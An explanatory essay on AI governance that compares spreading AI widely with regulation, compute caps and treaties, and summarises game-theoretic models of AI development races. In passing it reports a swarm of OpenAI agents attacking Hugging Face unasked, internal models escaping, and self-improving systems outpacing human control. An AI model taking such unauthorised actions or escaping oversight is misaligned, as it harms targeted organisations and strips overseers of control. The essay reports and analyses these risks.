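# Spreading advanced AI widely or governing it from above: distribution, regulation, international agreements and compute caps

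## The two strategies and why computing power matters to both

Societies can try to make advanced AI safe in two broad ways. One is distribution, which means spreading AI and the means to build and run it among many people and organisations so that none can dominate the others. The other is top-down governance, in which one or more states set and enforce rules such as laws, treaties and limits on computing power. Computing power, or compute, matters to both strategies because training or running a large AI system requires a stock of specialised chips. Whoever owns the chips strongly influences who benefits from AI, and a government that can count them can regulate their use.

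Advocates of both strategies made their case publicly on the same day, 28 July 2026. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that what matters about superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) is who will have access to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Two weeks later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

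The other publication of 28 July was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and wrote that companies must slow down now (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). By pacing he meant deliberately slowing progress, not halting it, so that developers have time to make each model safe and outsiders have time to confirm it.

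### The dangers each side ranks first

Three dangers recur throughout the debate. Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computers or designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Power concentration means that a few people, firms or governments can act without effective checks. Few people deny that all three dangers exist. Semafor's summary of an earlier essay by Amodei lists individuals making bioweapons, the AI itself seizing power, and autocratic states using AI for repression. People disagree mainly about which danger to fear most, because a measure against one can make another worse.

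Zuckerberg considers concentration the biggest AI risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'* recounts his main illustration, which is set in a courtroom. He argues that if only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, that person wins even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone has one, the advantage cancels out and justice improves. He applies the same reasoning to business and cybersecurity.

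In a courtroom, though, a judge gives each side its turn to answer before anything irreversible happens, but an attacker could release a pathogen before anyone has a chance to respond. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes this objection, arguing that a capable AI could help develop a vaccine after a malicious release, but many people would die in the meantime. How well distribution protects people from misuse therefore depends on whether defence can keep up with attack when both sides have the same AI, and the answer may differ between software and biology.

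The advocates of pacing worry most about loss of control, followed closely by misuse. They are particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei wrote that this process had begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. It is unclear whether spreading AI more widely would reduce this risk, because it might add defenders against a runaway system or add places where one could start.

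### What can be spread and what can be ruled

"Distribution" covers at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

- **Access** is the ability to use a model through somebody else's service. The company that runs the service can filter requests, change the model or close the account.
- **Weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.
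- **Compute** is the chips themselves, or guaranteed time on them.
- **Control** is the power to decide what a model learns to do, when it comes out and on what terms.

Meta's plans would spread access to AI more widely than control over it. The company wants to give every person an AI agent. It is also opening the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, and its independent board will approve the safety criteria for future releases. People outside Meta will therefore hold some of the weights, but the decision about what to release next will stay inside the company. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, a commentator's blog post, objects that an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms is no substitute for personal control over AI. That seems right about agents but less clearly right about open weights, because people who hold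 them can do as they like with that model, even though they get no say over its successor.

The tools of top-down governance differ just as much. Rules for developers can require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and admit outside evaluators before they train or release a model. Agreements between states are meant to bind companies in several countries at once, which is why the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted an international effort. Compute limits restrict how many chips an actor may have or what it may do with them. A state can impose such limits alone, as the United States did in October 2022 when it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI.

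People can support parts of either strategy without accepting all of it. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on what AI systems can do, but he would share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that officials can protect critical infrastructure, and he favours tighter rules on the physical production of harmful materials, Free Press Journal reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026) asked for a law with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and defended export controls against China. Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open weights, but it said it had never advocated banning them, as Willison (2026) noted. Representative Greg Casar considers all this too mild, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent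 AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Compute from the beginning

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model predicts its training data well. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights to turn an input into an output. A training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer, but a popular model produces billions of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of the total.

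The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers, roughly speaking. Chips have a speed, in operations per second, and a training run has a total:

*total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds*

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that speed with 20,000 H100s, the chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. Twice as many chips would take roughly half the time. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

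The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government of training runs above that size. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters of chips. The first threshold measures the total computation in a training run, while the second measures how fast a cluster can compute. Under a limit on speed alone, a developer can still reach a large total by training for longer.

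Developers buy so much compute because more of it has reliably made models better. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Over the same period, computing performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, a less than hundredfold increase, and the rest of the growth came from bigger clusters and budgets.

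This matters for distribution as much as for regulation. Running one copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while serving many thousands of users takes thousands of chips in data centres. If a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware, so nobody needs to own all the chips. But a person with a few chips can run far fewer copies of the model than a company with a million. Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource try to narrow the gap for academics. Governments can do this quickly by buying credits from the large cloud companies, but Sastry and colleagues point out that this strengthens those companies.

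### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. The case for regulating compute instead rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, described in early 2024.

Compute is *detectable*. The 20,000 chips in the example above would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sit in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is also *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can cut others off from it, and two users can't occupy the same chip at once. A published algorithm has neither feature, and when the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, it failed.

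Compute is also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Finally, its supply is *concentrated*. A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Rules that apply to these companies therefore cover most of the world's supply.

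The paper argues that these properties could let a government see who is able to build what, steer compute towards some uses or users, and enforce prohibitions. Its authors disagree about which of these policies would be desirable, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which model runs inside. Training might one day spread across many small sites. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time. Some dangerous systems need little compute, which is why the 2023 order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The paper also lists centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance, a concern Zuckerberg raises from the opposite side of the debate.

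The four properties most strongly support rules for very large projects, and are much less useful against a small group with a downloaded model.

### Three kinds of limit

Proposals to limit compute come in three forms with quite different effects. We can compare them in a hypothetical world with 20 million H100-equivalents, of which one company owns 4 million.

An absolute cap is a fixed limit on the compute in a training run, a facility or the world. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations per training run, our company could reach it in about 17 hours by using all its chips at the efficiency assumed earlier. It would then have to stop the run, but it could keep every chip, serve customers, and start another run the next day.

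Under a share cap, no actor may own or control more than a set fraction of all AI compute. If the cap were 10 per cent and the world's stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, a company with 4 million would have to give up 2 million. If the world's stock later doubled to 40 million, the company could own 4 million again. The cap therefore limits how much compute the company has relative to others, but not the overall scale of AI development.

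A research-compute limit caps the share of a company's compute that it can use to make AI more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies devote at least 70 per cent to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 per cent for capabilities, or 200,000 of our company's 4 million H100-equivalents. The company keeps its hardware and most of its revenue, but its models improve more slowly.

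These limits address different concerns. An absolute cap on training runs does not prevent concentration, since one company could own every chip on Earth and still comply. A share cap does limit concentration, but ten companies with a tenth of the computing power each could comply while racing one another as fast as they could. A limit on research compute slows all companies but does little to change which of them is largest. A government could combine the three, and a share cap already draws on both strategies because it uses a top-down rule to keep power spread out.

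### When leaving pays

Each of these arrangements should be judged by whether it survives when a participant can gain by leaving, because any of them can look good in theory as long as everyone keeps to it.

Competitive pressure is the incentive to drop a precaution because a rival who drops it would gain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 many AI company leaders saw a possible need to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had held back together.

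Roughly, a participant has reason to stay in an agreement while *p × L* is greater than *g*, where *g* is what it gains by leaving, *p* is the chance that the others notice in time to respond, and *L* is what it would lose from their response. Detectable and countable chips raise *p*, as does a long breakout time, which is the time a party that leaves or cheats needs to reach a dangerous capability. But if leaving could bring a lasting lead over every rival, *g* may be enormous, and even a good chance of detection may not be enough to make the participant stay.

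A company under a research-compute limit could also cheat covertly by having a customer generate training data on the chips set aside for outside use, then buying the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data, and would have auditors inside the companies check that they comply.

The same test applies to distribution. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it can withhold the weights of its next model. A company that gives away its models while it is trying to catch up may stop once keeping the weights to itself would bring it more money or power.

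## What models of AI races predict

Researchers have built formal models of how far competition pushes AI developers to give up safety. A modeller decides who the players are, what each can choose and what each could gain or lose, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. None of these models can forecast the real chance of a catastrophe, because the modellers have to assume the most important numbers. The models are more useful for working out whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, and what would reverse that effect.

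### Two teams at the precipice

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so once a team has won, the risk of disaster depends only on that team's precautions.

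Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling on capability, µ, sets how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so a reckless team can make up almost any gap in capability when µ is 1 or less, but often can't when µ is 5.

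Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know it. The weaker team can win only if its safety is more than 0.3 below the leader's. It will cut that far if winning at the lower safety level is worth more to it than letting the leader win, that is, if *s* − 0.3 > *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety and *e* is the level of enmity. To prevent this, the leader has to keep its own safety no higher than 0.3/*e*. With full enmity, the limit is 0.3, and the chance of disaster at that level is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which reduces the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

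The same teams choose different levels of safety if they know less. With full enmity, if each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the weaker team chooses 0.25. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If neither team knows even its own capability and µ is 1, both choose 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. In their equations below, *x* is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams. Safety equals 1 wherever a formula would give a higher value.

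| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster at low µ | Chance of disaster at higher µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everybody's | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

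Putting numbers into these equations gives the following chances of disaster, in per cent.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

Less enmity between teams and a higher µ never increase the danger. Surprisingly, more knowledge does, and teams are safest when none of them knows anything about any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters.

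More teams raise the danger when every team's capability is public. They also raise it when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, unless µ is high enough for complete safety. When teams know only their own capability, more teams raise the danger at low µ but can lower it at high µ. In the last two rows, it falls from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks there and five teams are seldom all weak.

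### Who counts as an extra racer

Distribution adds racers when it gives more organisations the compute, methods and money to try for the lead. A person who uses a finished model through a company's service, or runs downloaded weights on a few chips, isn't competing to build the next frontier system.

Two models from 2026 suggest that spreading advanced AI widely would be dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.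 In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put a size on the effect. In his model each lab decides how much of its compute goes to capability research, and the labs settle where

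*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

*V* is the amount by which one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe. *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner of the commercial race, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the right-hand side is about 8.3 per cent a month, and a lab refuses any delay that would lower the hazard by less than that. If one rule slowed all the labs equally, no lab would fall behind a rival, so the labs would jointly accept any delay that lowered the hazard by more than 0.25 per cent a month.

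In this scenario, three racing labs devote half their compute to capability research and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. With two labs, the share falls to 11 per cent and the risk to 53 per cent. With four or five, the labs devote as much compute as they can and the risk rises to 81 per cent. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent from an AI Futures Project scenario and chose κ so that three labs would race at 50 per cent, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. He also gave each added lab its own full supply of compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed pool, which is closer to what a share cap would do.

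Gan showed that one extreme form of distribution has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the whole hazard that its research added, so the labs would choose to slow down to the pace of the common rule. Actual open releases are much less complete and immediate. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

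None of these modellers counts power concentration as a disaster. A single careful monopolist would score very well on their measures even if it went on to dominate everyone else, so the models can't show whether one project is better than several. Enmity captures part of the problem, though, because teams that expect the winner to rule over them have an *e* close to 1 and will take risks to avoid losing. Limits on what a winner can do to the losers should therefore make the race itself safer.

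Sharing the winnings should help for the same reason. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* applies the Armstrong model to a windfall clause, a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits. In its formula, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The winner's expected payoff equals average safety, and a loser's is (1 − *e*) times that, where *e* is enmity. Even selfish teams could want such a deal, because for two fully informed teams with µ at 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises average safety from 33 to 58 per cent and each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.44, before subtracting what the winner gives away.

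### A lead and room for caution

People often argue that a developer well ahead of its rivals can be careful and still win. The Armstrong model supports this when capabilities are public, because the winner's safety level is then Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity between developers. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8.

A share cap could therefore make disaster more likely. If a cap on compute moves our two teams' capabilities from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.6, the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 90 per cent. A cap that evened out every team's resources would also reduce the spread of capabilities. This would lower µ, and teams would then get ahead mainly by being reckless.

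Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that the result depends on how performance affects safety. Developers in their model buy compute and split it between the two:

*performance = B × (compute for performance)^β*

*safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)*

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is, while α and β measure how well safety and performance grow with compute. The number θ measures the trade-off between safety and performance. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe.

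If θ is high, helping a laggard catch up makes both developers cut corners on safety. Subsidising the more productive developer is safer, although at very high θ it is better to subsidise nobody. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is safer, because narrowing the gap lets both developers stay careful, while widening it pushes the laggard to skimp on safety. At any θ, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely because nobody can then compete with it, but only if that developer values better performance solely as a way to win. The paper checks these claims by computing equilibria for many sets of numbers, but does not prove them in general. It considers the high-θ case probably the more likely one.

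Experiments with people show another danger of large gaps. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Recklessness among laggards matters less in the Armstrong model, where a laggard causes harm only if it wins. But if a losing company's system can also escape or help someone build a weapon, reckless laggards are dangerous even when they lose, and a share cap might reduce that danger by leaving fewer companies far behind.

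Researchers have also had language models play race games. In the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse (2026)*, a safe move advances a company by 1 point and an unsafe move by 1.5, so a company one point behind a safe rival can catch up in two unsafe rounds. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. An unsafe move always earns more in the round itself, but it raises the risk that the company loses all its earnings at the end. According to the paper's full title, leading language models followed extreme policies, while people varied more. This makes it doubtful that language models can stand in for company executives in these games.

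The leader also has to find it worthwhile to slow down for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities can outpace safety research. If safety is only a little behind, the leader may pause until either safety or the other firm catches up. If safety is far behind, the leader never pauses, because the wait would be so long that it prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

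Similar reasoning applies to countries. *America First*, a newsletter post, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, assuming no other country can produce a frontier model. Even if that is true, several American companies are racing one another, so the national lead gives none of them room for caution unless a government or an agreement restrains their competition.

### Rules that change the payoffs

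Suppose a regulator requires both of our original teams to keep their safety level at 0.9. The more capable team still wins, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 10 per cent. If only the more capable team commits to 0.9, the weaker team can win with a safety level just under 0.6, which puts the chance of disaster at about 40 per cent. The risk of losing by committing alone is one reason a company might ask for regulation while continuing to race.

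In Gan's scenario, one lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to almost nothing, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect competitors to slow down if one firm makes a credible promise of restraint. Gan found that rivals respond to small changes by slowing down if the prize for winning is large compared with the rest of the firm's value, and by speeding up if it is small.

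The labs would jointly prefer a common rule that leaves only 0.06 per cent of compute for capability research. It would stretch an 18-month period of rapid progress to 69 months, with a 6 per cent risk. If the rule could add no more than a year of delay, the risk would still be 47 per cent. Rules about safety effort alone reduce the risk less. When Gan required every lab in the model to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the labs raised their capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk fell only to 54 per cent.

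A rule can also be too strict. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which teams copy strategies that have done well. It distinguishes when safe behaviour is best for the teams collectively from when evolution selects it. A regulator is useful where safe behaviour is best but evolution doesn't select it.

In a simplified example, two teams can each develop AI safely, or unsafely and one and a half times as fast. The prize is worth 100 at the safe speed and 150 at the faster one, because the benefits arrive sooner, but an unsafe team loses everything with probability *p*. On average, two safe teams get 50 each, and two unsafe teams get 75(1 − *p*) each. If only one team is unsafe, it gets 150(1 − *p*) on average and the safe team gets nothing.

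- If *p* is below one third, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, so a rule that forces them to be safe costs them more than it saves.
- If *p* is between one third and about 78 per cent, both would be better off safe. In a population split evenly between the two kinds, though, the unsafe teams earn more and the others copy them. Here regulation helps.
- If *p* is above 78 per cent, safe teams earn more and regulation adds little.

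This counts only the teams' own losses. If a disaster also harms people outside the race, the range in which speed is worth the risk shrinks, and for a catastrophe it may disappear.

According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of later work by Han and co-authors, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can each reduce risk, but only taxes can over-regulate and suppress useful innovation.

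Making compute scarcer or more expensive doesn't reliably improve safety either. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. When α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71 if θ is 2, but by 1.19 if θ is 0.5. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but can lower the risk in an industry with few firms and raise it in one with many. A compute limit could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms by leaving them too little to spend on safety.

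No regulator sets the payoffs between states, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* examines when self-interest alone could lead two countries to a moratorium. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* represents the enmity between them. Suppose two countries are equal, and racing against a rival who pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent but brings a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing gives it 0.85 × (1 − 0.27*W*), and a mutual pause gives it 1 − 0.5*W*. On these assumptions, a country gains by breaking the moratorium only if *W* is above about 0.55, so the incentive to race depends on how much the loser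 stands to lose as well as on how dangerous the technology is.

### If safety sells, or nobody ever wins

Most of these results assume that the only effect of precautions is to slow development. If customers refuse unsafe products, the pressure to skip precautions weakens or reverses. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe; θ is then low or even negative. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings (2020)* includes a chance that the market finds out a team is unsafe and rejects its product. If that team is 50 per cent faster than its rival and is not found out, it takes 60 per cent of the market instead of half. A one-in-six chance of exposure cancels this gain, leaving aside the final prize and the cost of precautions.

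However, customers can reward only the safety they can see. A company that sells a reliable assistant may still take risks with an unreleased model inside its own data centres, and it will not lose business over this until something goes wrong.

The results also depend on the assumption of a single winner. When Gan halved κ, which made a head start count for less, the modelled racing labs cut capability research from 50 to 8 per cent of their compute and the risk fell from 75 to 49 per cent. A race should be less dangerous if customers can easily switch to whichever model is currently best than if the winner gains a permanent monopoly.

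Fudenberg and Koh removed the finish line altogether. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β (different quantities from the α and β above). The level of capability that safety research can handle rises at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. Whenever the leading firm goes above that level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how severe this risk is for firms that race:

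- If λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ > (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the paper's worked example, λ is 0.9, so both outcomes are possible. Relative to their initial profits, two level firms earn 0.40 each if both pace forever and 0.345 each if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too. Firms therefore need a reason to expect that others will slow down if they do, and a law or an agreement could provide one without changing any firm's profits. Faster safety research, meaning a higher *g*, also helps because it lowers both boundaries.

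This is more favorable to a share cap than the Armstrong model's result. Evenly matched firms can start pacing together at once, whereas a leader must first decide to wait for its rival. Equal shares of compute might make an agreement to pace easier to reach, though they would not make firms pace.

Fudenberg and Koh also come close to reversing the earlier finding that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so knowing a rival's strength only helps them judge when a gamble is worth taking. Firms that interact repeatedly can use the same knowledge to respond to each other's moves. If firms can hide a new model until they deploy it, one that breaks the pace can build a lead before the others respond, and at intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by placing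 outside evaluators inside the companies. Work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, as described by Jensen and colleagues, also finds that revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners all but guarantees victory.

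## Ways of spreading advanced AI

Race models include only the teams trying to build the next frontier system, but most people who get access to advanced AI just want to use it. A company can offer its model as a service or publish the weights. Volunteers can pool their machines to train a model, and governments can buy chips for public use or set up a joint developer. What people get depends on the channel, and in most cases someone can later take back part of it.

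### An agent for everyone

People need little more than a phone to use a company's model, because the company pays for the chips. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for anyone who wants more compute. He expects the auction to give everyone the lowest possible price and to send capacity wherever people collectively value it most. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so when compute is scarce, a wealthy firm with a trivial task can outbid a poor student with an important one. The amount of compute everyone can count on therefore depends on how much the free version includes, and Zuckerberg gives no figure.

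Prices are falling. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, reported that paid use grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026 while spending grew 7.6-fold, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. The average price of a token, a short piece of text, fell by 83 per cent.

The provider can withdraw nearly all of this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a provider's power to monitor users and shut them out helps to stop criminals. But that power also leaves every other user dependent on the company. Zuckerberg offers one limit on it, a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people tell their agents. That would be a large change, since Axios reported that Meta could train its systems on nearly every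 interaction with its current assistant, although Meta had recently added an incognito mode. A private mode would protect people's data, but the company could still cut off their access.

Zuckerberg argues more broadly that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that safety has to come from people and institutions that check one another. He therefore thinks each AI agent should pursue its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and several labs should build models with different values. In his view, the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, even for responsible reasons.

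He wants police and armed forces to have more compute than the people they are trying to stop, and sometimes better models. He also supports export controls on chips to slow foreign labs, so the plan spreads agents around the world but not the means of building them.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's argument, as he partly admits. Suppose a self-improving system runs on 1 per cent of the world's compute and finds a way to get 100 times as much out of each chip. It then has 100 units of effective compute against 99 for everyone else combined. Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing the significant majority to people's own goals. But in this example, the system has more effective compute than everyone else even though 99 per cent of the world's compute is serving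 people. The balance survives only if other labs make the same discovery at about the same time or copy it quickly. Zuckerberg thinks several labs might make it together, and he observes that rivals copy innovations within months, but even that could be too slow if the system keeps improving.

Zuckerberg also argues that billions of people will adopt agents only if they trust them, so mass adoption would mean that developers had aligned AI with individuals' interests. But people can trust an agent that behaves well every day and still be wrong about what it would do in a situation they have never seen. They also learn little from using it about a self-improving system inside a lab, which by his own account would be pursuing its own goals.

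The main objection to the essay is that an agent from one company lets more people use AI while the company keeps control of it. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore writing for the Lowy Institute, point out that Zuckerberg made a similar case in 2015 for subsidised Facebook access in developing countries, and that Facebook benefited most. They argue that Meta could make its users more capable while gaining more control over the technology itself. They add that access in Southeast Asia depends on who controls chips, energy and infrastructure, and that a model built around other societies' languages may serve people there poorly.

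Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta, even if those systems were fully open. His objection is strongest for a hosted agent that manages someone's money, health and correspondence, because moving all of that to a competitor could be difficult.

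### Weights that nobody can take back

People who download a model's weights can run it privately, adapt it to their own work and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a developer that releases weights gives up most of its ability to prevent misuse.

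A developer that releases a model openly keeps some control over it. It can attach conditions to the licence, but these are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. The developer can also withhold details of how it trained the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without such details, users can alter the model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or make its successor in the same way.

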